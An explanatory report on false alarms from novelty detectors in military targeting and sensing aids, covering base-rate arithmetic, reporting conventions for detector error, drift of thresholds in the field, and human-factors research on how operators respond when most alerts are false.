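# False alarms from novelty detectors and the alert burden on military operators

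## What a novelty flag is and what the operator must do with it

A novelty detector is software that warns the user of a machine-learning system when an input looks unlike the system's training data. Engineers call such an input out-of-distribution, and the warning is a novelty flag. In military targeting and sensing aids, the flag reaches an operator who must decide whether to trust the aid's label on a radar track, drone video or satellite image. Every flag takes time and attention from the operator's other tasks, and the combined demand from all flags is the alert burden. When most flags are false or useless, operators may respond late, ignore them or switch them off. Commanders and developers then come under pressure to make the detector less sensitive, a change that lets more unfamiliar objects pass without a warning.

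### From a detection to a flag

In a common design for an aid that looks for vehicles in overhead images, a neural network first draws boxes around the parts of the image that seem to contain an object. For each box, it computes one number for each class it knows (tank, truck, car and so on), and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The operator sees the class with the highest probability. The probabilities cover only the known classes, with no option for "none of the above", so if a bus appears and the training data held no buses, it is still labelled a tank, truck or car. Funk, Lynch and colleagues, in *Detecting Novel Objects and Anomalies in Marine Imagery using VIAME*, show a case from satellite imagery in which the software found a bus and labelled it a small car.

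The wrong label can also come with a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace part of the problem to softmax, which uses the exponential function, so a small increase in one of its inputs can change the probabilities a great deal. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, built images that people cannot recognise as anything, and leading networks of the time labelled them as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that, for a wide family of networks, confidence can come arbitrarily close to certainty if the input lies far enough from the training data.

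Real sensor images may never be that far from the training data, and there is also contrary evidence. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, which is roughly the best guess one could make without looking at the input. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than correctly classified ones. The probability on the screen therefore gives the operator some warning, but not a reliable one.

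A novelty detector therefore usually computes its own score. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, tested a simple detector on a classifier of targets in radar images. The classifier reduces each image to a list of 256 numbers before it picks a class. The detector keeps these lists for a reference set of familiar images and measures how far each one lies from its nearest neighbour in the set. It sets the threshold at the value that 99% of these distances do not exceed. It flags a new image if the distance to the nearest reference image is greater than the threshold. This threshold is set to flag about 1% of familiar images, and on fresh images of the same kind the researchers measured 1.3 to 1.6%. This is the false alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs that the detector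 flags. The share of flags that are false is a different quantity and can be far larger.

Each input is either novel or familiar, and the detector either flags it or does not.

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Novel input | Correct flag | Missed novelty |
| Familiar input | False flag | Correct silence |

Loosening the threshold means raising the score that an input must exceed to be flagged. This removes some false flags on familiar but slightly odd images, but it also removes some correct flags on mildly novel ones, so the detection rate (the share of novel inputs that the detector flags) falls. Tightening the threshold lowers the required score, which adds flags of both kinds and raises the detection rate.

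In practice, the novelty scores of familiar and novel inputs overlap, so no threshold can avoid both false alarms and missed novelties. Funk and colleagues trained their software on 42 classes of object in satellite images and held back 18 others as novelties. The average novelty score was 0.930 for known objects and 0.977 for novel ones. A randomly chosen novel object scored higher than a randomly chosen known one about 77% of the time. For the remaining pairs, no threshold classifies both objects correctly. The software can score only the objects that its underlying detector finds, so eight helicopters and eighteen rail tank cars that the detector missed got no score.

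Funk and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the analyst. In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) leave it to the end user and the risk tolerance of the application. They worked with infrared images of military and civilian vehicles, and in one test held back the T-72 tank as an unknown type. In their paper, a "false alarm" is an unknown vehicle that the software accepts as known, which is a missed novelty in the table above.

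### False, nuisance and useful flags

Suppose that a vehicle classifier was trained on summer images of ten vehicle types, and that the unit using it moves north in November. A flag on a familiar tank in a green field, seen from an angle that the training images cover well, is a false flag. Once it snows, every image differs from the training data, and a flag on any of them is correct about novelty. If the classifier still labels tanks as tanks, the flag does not change what the operator should do, so it is a nuisance flag. If snow hides the outline of the hull and the classifier labels a tank as a "truck", the flag is useful because it gives the operator a reason to look again before acting on the wrong label.

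A new camouflage pattern works the same way, and the operator sees an identical flag in both cases. An unknown vehicle type is different, because the classifier has no correct label to give. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about novel classes in general. Even then, the flag matters only if the mistake has consequences. Two models of hostile armoured carrier may call for the same response, whereas a bus labelled "small car" may hold forty passengers.

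Snow has caused this problem in practice. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, the reporter Katrina Manson says that when US forces set up a targeting cell for Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms did not suit the country, the snow or the tanks, so staff gathered new data and had the algorithms retrained overnight. A 2024 Nordot news item, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. At 30%, if every tank in snow had been flagged, about seven in ten flags would have marked a wrong identification.

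Other tests found the opposite. Rainey and colleagues trained their radar classifier on simulated images with heavy artificial noise, then showed it clean simulated images, more than half of which were the originals of the noisy training images. Across four versions of the classifier, the detector flagged 48 to 92% of the clean images. The classifier labelled 91 to 99% of the clean images correctly and did about as well on the flagged ones, so nearly all the flags were nuisance flags. The flags were more informative on real radar images taken from similar angles, where the classifier was right on 52 to 78% of flagged images and 76 to 92% of unflagged ones. Even so, it mislabelled 8 to 24% of the unflagged images. Rainey and colleagues conclude that novelty, as this detector measures it, is a poor proxy for whether the classifier can do its job.

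Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found much the same with an aid that locates the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image. Their novelty detector checks four simple properties of each image, including brightness and colour saturation. In heavy simulated fog it flagged about 95% of all images, made up of 28% in which the aid had made an error and 67% in which it had found the runway correctly. They regard this as acceptable because such conditions are rare. A unit fighting through a winter cannot count on that, since the unfamiliar weather may last for months.

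Some researchers separate relevant from irrelevant novelties in advance. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) defines nuisance novelty as something new that is irrelevant to the task. Its example is a sensor that someone has knocked over, which rotates the picture, so the software keeps reporting new kinds of activity although people are doing the same things as before. Funk and colleagues list weather, season, viewpoint and lighting as changes that should raise no alarm. Based on the Maven figures, such a list seems too simple, because snow is irrelevant only if the classifier can handle it. The distinction still matters because a better novelty detector can reduce false flags, but even a perfect one would raise every nuisance flag.

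Deciding whether a flag is false or correct involves some choice. When Guérin and colleagues raised the brightness of test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no clear point at which the photographs went from familiar to novel.

### How a novelty flag differs from a hazard alarm

A novelty flag means that the aid's answer may be wrong, whereas a terrain warning in a cockpit means that there may be a hill ahead. The flag does not indicate whether the object in the box is hostile, friendly or harmless.

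*AC 25.1322-1* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner alerts, classes terrain warnings as time-critical and says their wording should prompt an immediate, instinctive action, such as "Pull up". No such instruction fits a novelty flag. It more closely resembles the failure flag in the same guidance, which marks an instrument whose reading has failed. It is closer still to the integrity alert of a satellite navigation receiver, which DOT (2013), a US Department of Transportation document, describes as an indication that positioning performance does not meet requirements. But that alert is based on a stated requirement, whereas a novelty detector's threshold is a distance between lists of numbers, and its relation to actual error varies with the classifier and the scene.

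The FAA also separates false alerts, which are caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, from nuisance alerts, which come from a system working as designed but are unnecessary in the circumstances. These categories do not fit novelty flags exactly. A detector with a built-in false alarm rate of 1% is working as designed when it flags a familiar tank, so the flag would be a nuisance alert under the FAA's definitions, but it is a false flag in this report. Anyone applying aviation statistics to novelty detectors has to account for this difference.

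A pilot usually learns soon after a terrain warning whether there was a hill, but the operator of a targeting aid often never learns whether a novelty flag was right. To judge the flag, the operator would have to know what the training data contained, and few users do. Knowing what the object really was would help the operator check the label, but after a strike there may be little left to identify, and after a decision not to fire the vehicle drives away. If the label turns out to be correct, the operator is likely to remember the flag as false, even though the scene may well have been novel.

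### The operator's choices and the time available

An operator who sees a flag can check another sensor, such as by turning an infrared camera on a radar contact. This is often the best test of the label, but it takes the camera away from what it was watching. Asking a supervisor or another crew adds a second judgement but occupies two people. Waiting may produce a closer or clearer view. The operator can also proceed on the label, which is right if the flag is a nuisance but could be disastrous if it is useful. Or the operator can mute the flag, which saves attention for the rest of the mission but also hides useful flags. Civil aviation allows for some muting, and a US rule for airliners requires a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert when the alerting function has failed and interferes with safe flying (FAA, 2022).

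The operator's choices depend on how much time is available. In air defence, a missile detected 25 kilometres away and flying at 300 metres per second arrives in a little over 80 seconds, and a twenty-second check with a second radar takes about a quarter of that time. An aircraft crew protecting itself has less time. A missile flying at 600 metres per second covers three kilometres in five seconds, which is too short to consult anyone or wait for more information, so the crew must decide before take-off how to respond to a flag.

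Strike missions vary more, because an operator can take a second look at a building but may lose a moving launcher in the time that takes. Bateman and Manson report that Ukraine sometimes responded within seconds of an American detection. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, an average of one every 17 seconds around the clock. It also relays Manson's view that the ability to cross-check is eroding. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) recounts how one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Working at that pace invites automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking other evidence.

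Operators can quickly give up on a distracting display, as analysts did during Maven's first deployment, in Somalia. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explains that the software assessed each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and that it picked up everything. The analysts very soon stopped using it, then came back to it after a specialist joined them and helped adjust it. Maven was marking detected objects rather than novelty, but a novelty flag would blink in the same way if its score hovered around the threshold.

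Most of the evidence on how operators respond to false alerts comes from cockpit and air traffic alarms, air defence systems and laboratory tasks rather than from novelty detectors. It is still relevant because in each case someone busy has to decide whether an interruption deserves attention, and experience of false alerts can make responses to true ones slower or rarer, which is known as the cry wolf effect. It is uncertain how strongly these findings carry over to novelty flags. Pilots and controllers can often see that an alarm was false, and they learn from it, whereas users of novelty flags may come to trust or distrust them on thin evidence. Many hazard alarms come with a drilled response that is usually safe to carry out, but an air defence crew that holds fire because of a novelty flag may lose the ship. Novelty flags also tend to come in clusters, since one snowfall changes every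 image, while many laboratory studies scatter their false alarms at random. An enemy can also cause novelty flags on purpose, with new paint or decoys.

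## How a small error rate becomes a stream of false alerts

How far an operator should trust a flag depends as much on how rare novel objects are as on the detector's false alarm rate. When nearly everything in view is familiar, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar objects can easily produce more false alerts than there are novel objects.

### From error rates to the share of true flags

Suppose an aid finds 2,000 objects an hour, counting each object once however long it stays in view, and 1% of them are novel. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 19 of the 20 novel objects and 99 of the 1,980 familiar ones. The operator would see 118 alerts, of which 19 are true. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, is therefore 16%.

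For any detector, let p be the share of inputs that are novel, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Then

PPV = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

The numerator is the share of all inputs that are correctly flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged at all. The ratio of true flags to false ones is d/f multiplied by p/(1 − p). In the example, the detector flags novel objects at 19 times the rate of familiar ones, but familiar objects are 99 times as common, so it raises 19 true flags for every 99 false ones.

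The table varies the example. The last column assumes that the operator spends 15 seconds checking each flag.

| Novel objects | False alarm rate | True flags an hour | False flags an hour | PPV | Checking time an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 19 | 99 | 16% | 29.5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1.9 | 99.9 | 1.9% | 25.5 minutes |
| 1% | 1% | 19 | 19.8 | 49% | 9.7 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.9 | 20 | 8.7% | 5.5 minutes |

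In the first case, the operator spends about half of each hour checking flags, including nearly 25 minutes on familiar objects. If the flags arrive at random, about half of them appear while the operator is still busy with an earlier one. When novel objects become ten times rarer, PPV falls to about 2%. A true flag then appears about every half hour, but the operator still spends 25 minutes an hour on checks.

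Raising the detection rate barely improves PPV. Detecting every novel object in the first case would raise it only from 16% to 17%. Lowering the false alarm rate improves PPV far more, but the rate required depends on how rare novel objects are. For half the flags to be true, the false alarm rate must be just under 1% when one object in a hundred is novel, and just under 0.1% when one in a thousand is. The share of novel objects is usually the least certain of the three numbers. It differs between a quiet coast road and a front where the enemy has just brought in new vehicles, and it can be tiny, as the share of hostile aircraft was over Iraq in 2003.

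Some of the 19 true flags may also be nuisance flags. If the classifier is right about flagged objects as often as the one that Rainey and colleagues tested on real radar images, it would mislabel only four to nine of the 19 objects, which account for 4 to 8% of all the flags the operator checks. PPV can be high even when the burden is at its worst. If snow makes all 2,000 objects novel, the detector flags 1,900 of them and every flag is true, but checking them would take almost eight hours of work for each hour of operation.

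Published test results tend to hide the effect of rarity. Most papers summarise a detector by its AUC (or AUROC), the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so it stays the same however rare novel inputs are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes precision-recall curves, which plot PPV against the detection rate, as particularly informative when novel inputs are rare, but they help only if the test has a realistic mix of novel and familiar inputs. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested 15 detectors on simulated robots and simple games, and paired every anomalous moment with a normal one. That is a fair way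 to compare detectors, but on such an even mix the detector in the running example would have a PPV of 95% instead of 16%.

### From frames to hours

The example counts each object once, but many detectors score every video frame separately. At 30 frames a second and a 5% false alarm rate, each familiar vehicle in view produces 1.5 false flags a second, or 5,400 an hour. Mittag and colleagues tested detectors whose thresholds let about 5% of normal time steps raise an alarm, which comes to about 50 alarms in a fault-free run of 1,000 steps.

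A common answer is a persistence rule, under which the software alerts the operator only if the detector flags, say, at least three frames in a window of five. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance that a familiar object meets this condition is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12% per window. The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five false flags. With six separate windows a second, the 5,400 false flags an hour shrink to about 25 false alerts. If the software instead moves the window along one frame at a time, there are more chances to cross the line and the figure is about 70. The delay is slight, since three frames take a tenth of a second. A novel object that the detector flags in 95% of frames would still pass the test in 99.9% of windows.

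Independence is a poor assumption for video because successive frames are nearly identical. A familiar truck with an unusual load may score above the threshold in the first frame and in every later one. In the extreme case, the detector flags 5% of familiar vehicles in all their frames and the other 95% in none. The rate per frame is still 5%, but the persistence rule removes none of the false alerts. If vehicles flagged in every frame account for one of the five percentage points and the other four are independent errors, about 1.1% of windows produce a false alert, nine times the rate when all errors are independent.

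There is some evidence that such objects exist. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that birds with rare shapes or colours often got very high novelty scores, sometimes higher than those of most truly novel objects, although "bird" was a familiar class. The test used still photographs, but a bird's shape and colour do not change between frames, so a detector could flag the same bird repeatedly. Software that tracks each object can merge its repeated flags into one, which brings the count back to the running example's 99 false flags an hour.

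In one maritime test, false alarms were far more frequent than theory predicted. Ships broadcast their identity and position over a radio system called AIS, which does not prevent them from sending a false identity. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, built a detector that recognises transmitters by small imperfections in their signals and rejects any that match no enrolled ship. It keeps a running total for each ship, which rises with each unusual transmission and falls with each typical one, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The theory assumes that scores are independent and distributed as they were at calibration. At one threshold it predicted at least 21,000 transmissions between false alarms, but the researchers measured about 108 on signals recorded at least ten days after enrolment. At a threshold more than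 three times as high, the predicted figure was over a hundred trillion and the measured figure was about 433. The researchers attribute the gap to day-to-day changes in the signals, so correlation between transmissions may be only part of the cause. Whatever the cause, a false alarm rate derived from a formula that assumes independence should be measured before anyone quotes it.

Longer windows also delay alarms. When Mittag and colleagues averaged their detector's score over 20 steps instead of using each step alone, its AUC rose from 0.929 to 0.969, but the average delay before an alarm grew from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Four extra steps take about 0.13 seconds in video at 30 frames a second, but 16 seconds with a radar that updates every four seconds. That is a fifth of the time available against the missile in the earlier air defence example.

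### Two meanings of FPR95

Many papers report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Papers differ on which class counts as positive, so a reader has to know which one a paper uses before interpreting its FPR95.

If novel inputs are the positive class, the threshold catches 95% of them, and FPR95 is the false alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags. If familiar inputs are the positive class, the threshold leaves 95% of them unflagged, and FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector misses. The false alarm rate is then 5%, regardless of the FPR95.

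Mittag and colleagues use the first convention and report 12.8% for their detector and 82.9% for the worst of the 15. Wu and colleagues use the second. In the running example, an FPR95 of 12.8% under the first convention means 253 false flags and 19 true ones, which would give an operator 68 minutes of checking every hour. Under the second, it means 99 false flags and about 17 true ones, which would take 29 minutes.

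Some definitions do not specify which class is positive. *FARE* (2025), on recognising faces by radar, defines FPR95 as the false positive rate when the true positive rate reaches 95%. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) reports the true negative rate at the same point, which is 100% minus FPR95, so a high figure is good, but the positive class is again unclear. Anyone quoting such a figure should first check how the paper sets the threshold. The AUC avoids this problem because it is the same whichever class is positive.

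### What detectors achieved in 2025 and 2026

The detector in the running example is very good by recent standards. If the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, its detection rate of 95% with 5% false alarms corresponds to an AUC of 0.99. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 would flag 43% of familiar inputs to catch 95% of novel ones, or catch only 57% of novel inputs with 5% false alarms. Real scores may not follow such curves, but the conversion can still be close. Abdul Razak and colleagues cite an earlier AIS detector with an AUC of 0.943 that caught 72% of signals from unknown ships at 5% false alarms, the same rate the conversion gives.

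For infrared images, Cuellar and colleagues report AUCs without fixing a threshold. On the US Army's vehicle images, their method reached 0.90 when it had to reject the T-72 tank, an anti-aircraft vehicle and two civilian types. It reached 0.87 when the known types were wheeled and the unknown ones tracked, and 0.79 when these groups were swapped. Under the bell-curve conversion, these AUCs correspond to false alarm rates of 43 to 69% at 95% detection. Using a deeper network raised the share of known vehicles labeled correctly from 82.9% to 83.8% but lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.82.

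Other tests did fix a threshold. One, in *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection* (Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos, 2025), used images of aircraft and drones photographed from other aircraft.

| Test | Threshold | Familiar inputs flagged | Novel inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship radio signals, Istanbul Strait (Abdul Razak and colleagues) | Reset on early traffic from known ships in the later recordings | 5.3% | 88.8% |
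| Aircraft and drones seen from the air (Loukovitis and colleagues) | Set to catch 95% of unknown objects | 28–37% | 95% |
| Radar images of vehicles (Rainey and colleagues) | Set to flag 1% of familiar images | 1.0–1.7% | 100% of household objects and pure noise |
| Everyday photographs (Wu and colleagues) | Set to leave 95% of familiar objects unflagged | 5% | 7–47% |

The maritime detector comes closest to the running example. Its false alarm rate ranged from 3.0 to 9.2% across five separately trained versions, in a test that included 31 unknown ships. It used up to 50 transmissions from each ship to reach these figures. A ship under way transmits every 2 to 10 seconds, so 50 transmissions take about two to eight minutes. That delay is acceptable for a harbour authority but too long for an air defence crew.

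The aerial figures assume the most natural reading of the error measure that Loukovitis and colleagues use, and the range covers different combinations of inputs to their score. At those rates, an operator in the running example would face 560 to 735 false flags and need 2.4 to 3.1 hours of checking for every hour of operation. Even with the threshold loosened to catch only 80% of unknown objects, the score flags 16 to 21% of known ones. These results are also on the favourable side, because the researchers trained the score on sample unknown objects from the same source as the test. They add that much of the trouble in aerial images comes from background clutter, where the software draws a box around something that is not an object.

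The excellent radar result in the table comes from an easy task, telling a tank from a photograph of a household object. *GEPC* (2026) uses another fairly easy task, with radar images of the sea in which patches of empty water count as familiar and any patch with a ship counts as novel. A good score on such a task gives little idea of how well a detector would pick out an unknown warship among known ones.

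Tests can also overstate detection rates for novel objects. As *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains, object detectors discard everything below a confidence threshold, so a test that scores only boxed objects leaves out any unknown vehicle the detector discarded.

A runway test counted whether the aid was wrong rather than whether the image was novel. Dario and colleagues ran their novelty detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the aid had not seen in training. The detector flagged 19.1% of the images, made up of 4.1% where the aid had made an error and 15.0% where it had found the runway correctly. The aid was therefore wrong on about 21% of the flagged images, compared with 20% of the unflagged ones, so in ordinary conditions a flag was almost no help in judging whether the aid was right. When the researchers added two other kinds of monitor, the three together correctly rejected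 9.7% of images and wrongly rejected 31.1%.

The photograph results in the table cover seven published scoring methods, and even the best missed more than half of the novel objects. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to errors in the test. Of the 1,852 photographs in the supposedly novel set, 104 showed at least one object from a familiar class, such as a car. Such objects made up 12.75% and 13.77% of the detections in the set for two object detectors trained on different data, which the paper's abstract gives as up to 13%. When the novelty detector correctly leaves such a car unflagged, the test counts it as a missed novelty. This inflated FPR95 by 9.9 and 5.6 percentage points. Taking ten points off the best result would still leave more than four in ten novel objects unflagged, so the mislabelling does not explain most of the misses.

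Tests can also count correct flags as false alarms. Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the images in a familiar set of street scenes, and 8.7% in a set of everyday photographs, contain an unlabelled unknown object. If a detector correctly flags one of these images, the flag is counted as false. To keep the apparent false alarm rate at 5%, engineers then have to set the threshold so that the detector flags fewer images, and it misses more real novelties. Wu and colleagues used another AI model to search for the unlabelled objects, so both estimates contain some error.

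### Why the rate shifts in the field

Engineers usually set the threshold on validation data, which are familiar images held out of training. The false alarm rate they chose holds in the field only if inputs there get the same distribution of scores, and for several reasons they may not.

The validation data may resemble the training data too closely. Dario and colleagues put all images of a given runway in either the training set or the validation set, because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies in both. With a random split, the measured false alarm rate is too low, and the rate rises when the detector is used in a new place. In a small validation set, the measured rate also varies by chance. On 1,000 familiar images, a true rate of 1% means ten flags on average, but a particular set could easily produce six or fifteen.

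A change in the sensor or its viewpoint can have a much larger effect. Rainey and colleagues set their detector's threshold to flag 1% of familiar simulated images. At that threshold, it flagged 9 to 33% of real radar images of the same ten vehicle types from similar angles, depending on the classifier version and a detector setting. When the radar looked down at about 30 degrees instead of 14 to 17, it flagged 65 to 96%, although that set had only 114 images of two vehicle types. An operator who had been promised one flag per hundred vehicles could get dozens, many of them on vehicles that the classifier had labelled correctly. These flags are not strictly false, because both changes are real novelties. The classifier versions differed only in the random numbers that started their training, yet one of them flagged about half as many of the real images as the other three.

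The false alarm rate can drift even when the sensor and the known objects stay the same. Abdul Razak and colleagues used one receiver throughout. At least ten days after enrolment, the threshold from the enrolment session would have flagged 20.9% of known ships, compared with 5.3% for the threshold they reset. In the running example, 20.9% means 414 false flags an hour and 108 minutes of checking. Most of the change came quickly. The researchers scored how unusual genuine signals looked on average, with 1.00 meaning that the signals matched the calibration data. The score was 1.48 for signals recorded at least half an hour after enrolment, 1.53 after about five days and 1.61 after ten days or more. A detector tested in the morning may therefore have a different false alarm rate that afternoon.

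Mittag and colleagues found that scores also drifted within single runs, even when nothing was wrong. When they labelled the later part of fault-free runs as anomalous, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect the nonexistent fault. A field trial that compares the end of a mission with its beginning could produce the same false result.

Developers also need examples of novel objects to judge what a threshold will catch, and they may not have the right ones. When Loukovitis and colleagues trained their score on unknown objects from elsewhere, the AUC fell from 0.897 to 0.867 with everyday photographs, 0.835 with artificial data and 0.823 with a different set of drone images, even though the drone images looked most relevant. The problem is harder for military developers, since the vehicles that matter most may be ones nobody on their side has photographed.

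### How the load compares with control rooms

Operators of refineries and chemical plants have long had the same problem, and their industries have published limits on alarms. The main references are EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (4th edition, 2024), an industry guide known as EEMUA 191, and the international standard IEC 62682. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) reports that the standard recommends at most ten alarms in any ten minutes. A table of typical targets from Emerson, which sells control systems, has the same limit. It also lists a target of fewer than 12 alarms an hour on average for each operator, with action needed above 18.

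The running example produces 118 flags an hour, nearly ten times Emerson's target, and almost 20 in an average ten minutes, twice the ceiling for the worst ten minutes. Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* is looser, giving about two alarms a minute as the most that a process operator can handle for long, and the example is right at that limit. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, warns in a briefing note that operators facing as few as ten alarms a minute will soon abandon the alarm list in an emergency. If a snowfall made every object novel, the example would produce more than 30 flags a minute.

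Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% reduces the load to 39 flags an hour, still more than three times Emerson's target. That averages six or seven flags in ten minutes, but if they arrive at random, about one ten-minute period in 15 will contain more than ten. The threshold for action in Emerson's table is more than one period in 20. Even with no false flags, the 19 true flags an hour would exceed the hourly target. If novel objects make up only 0.1% of the total, the target can be met, but only if the false alarm rate is cut to about 0.5%.

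These limits apply only roughly to novelty flags. A process alarm usually requires the operator to act on the plant, which may take longer than a 15-second check of a label. But the limits cover all the alarms that reach one operator, whereas novelty flags come on top of radio calls, threat warnings and the targeting task.

Officers on a ship's bridge are in a position closer to a military operator's, because they also watch sensors while doing another job. On one cruise ship passing through the Strait of Gibraltar at night, Schliemann-Haug and colleagues counted 163 alarms on the bridge in 2 hours and 41 minutes, almost all from the radars and the electronic chart. That is about 61 an hour, half the load in the running example. The officers steered mainly by looking out of the windows, and when asked how many alarms there had been, they guessed 50 to 70.

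## How people respond when most alerts are false

An operator who sees 99 false flags for every 19 true ones may stop acting on flags. The operator may also lose faith in the detector and start checking labels it did not flag. Alarm researchers treat these as separate behaviours and have measured both in the laboratory.

### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means taking the action an alert is meant to prompt, and reliance means taking no extra precaution when there is no alert. An operator complies with a novelty flag by rechecking the aid's label, and relies on the detector by accepting an unflagged label without rechecking it.

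The human factors researcher Joachim Meyer drew this distinction, and Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain the reasoning behind it in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. When an alert sounds, the operator needs to know how likely it is to be true, which is the PPV. When there is no alert, the operator needs to know how likely it is that nothing is wrong, which is the negative predictive value (NPV). False alarms lower the PPV and so should reduce compliance, while misses lower the NPV and so should reduce reliance.

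In the running example, the detector leaves 1,882 objects an hour unflagged and only one of them is novel, so the NPV is above 99.9%. The PPV is 16%. By Meyer's reasoning, the operator should doubt the detector when it flags an object and trust it otherwise. Even so, the absence of a flag is less reassuring than this NPV suggests, because the aid can still mislabel an unflagged object, as Rainey and colleagues found.

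Meyer also modelled the decision to comply as a comparison of expected costs. Suppose that ignoring a true alert costs m and acting on a false one costs c. Acting is better on average when

PPV × m > (1 − PPV) × c, or PPV > c / (c + m).

If ignoring a true flag and checking a false one are equally harmful, acting on a flag is worthwhile only when the PPV exceeds 50%. At a PPV of 16%, it is worthwhile only if ignoring a true flag does more than about five times as much harm as a wasted check. That is easier to believe when the flagged object may be a bus full of civilians than when it is probably a familiar truck under snow.

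### Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms

When people have no way to tell true alarms from false ones, many answer some and ignore others, although following this formula would mean answering all or none. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms with a PPV of 25, 50 or 75%. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that most participants in that study roughly matched their response rate to the PPV, which is called probability matching. Only about 10% answered all the alarms or none.

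Probability matching is a poor strategy when all alarms look alike. At a PPV of 25%, a person who answers a random quarter of alarms makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. Matching does catch a quarter of the real problems, but if missing a problem is harmful enough to justify answering some of the alarms, it is harmful enough to justify answering all of them, provided there is time.

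False alarms can also slow people's responses without making them ignore alerts. Manzey and colleagues cite work by Getty and others (1995), who found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alerts were true, but clearly shifted to responding slowly when only 25% were.

Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments with 256 participants. In the simplest, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, showing a red light for those it judged bad and a green light for those it judged good. The system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of bad containers, which gave five groups PPVs of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The students could not check whether an alarm was true. They practised on 100 containers with feedback,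 and the researchers then told them exactly how often the system was right.

By the second test block, students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% answered about 16% of them, and those with PPVs of 70% and 90% answered almost all. At PPVs of 50% and below, the average response rate followed the PPV closely, which looks like probability matching, but few individual students matched that average. Of the 35 students in the three groups at or below 50%, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. A unit that logs only its average response rate could therefore miss that some operators have stopped using the alerts.

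Ignoring alarms was also sensible under the rules of this game. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so complying with an alarm gained points on average only when the PPV was above 50%. The students in the three groups with low PPVs also completed more supply orders than the others. An operator who could lose a ship by ignoring a true alert has very different incentives.

### What changes when people can check an alarm

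Most operators can check a novelty flag, for example with another sensor. Manzey and colleagues added such a check to the plant simulation. It took about eight seconds, always gave the right answer, and kept the student from working on supply orders while it ran. They later made the check longer, and in a final version added a third task. The table gives the most common response to an alarm, where "act" means acting without a check.

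| Version | Students | PPV 10% | PPV 30% | PPV 70% | PPV 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check possible | 56 | Ignore | Ignore | Act | Act |
| Check takes about 8 seconds | 80 | Check | Check | Check | Act |
| Check takes about 14 seconds | 60 | Check | Check | Check | Act |
| Check possible, third task added | 60 | Ignore | Check | Act | Act |

The eight-second check almost eliminated the cry wolf effect. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them, and nobody in the two groups with the lowest PPVs ignored as many as 90%. Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when 10% were true, but on 82% when 70% were true, because they trusted the more reliable alarms enough to act more often without checking.

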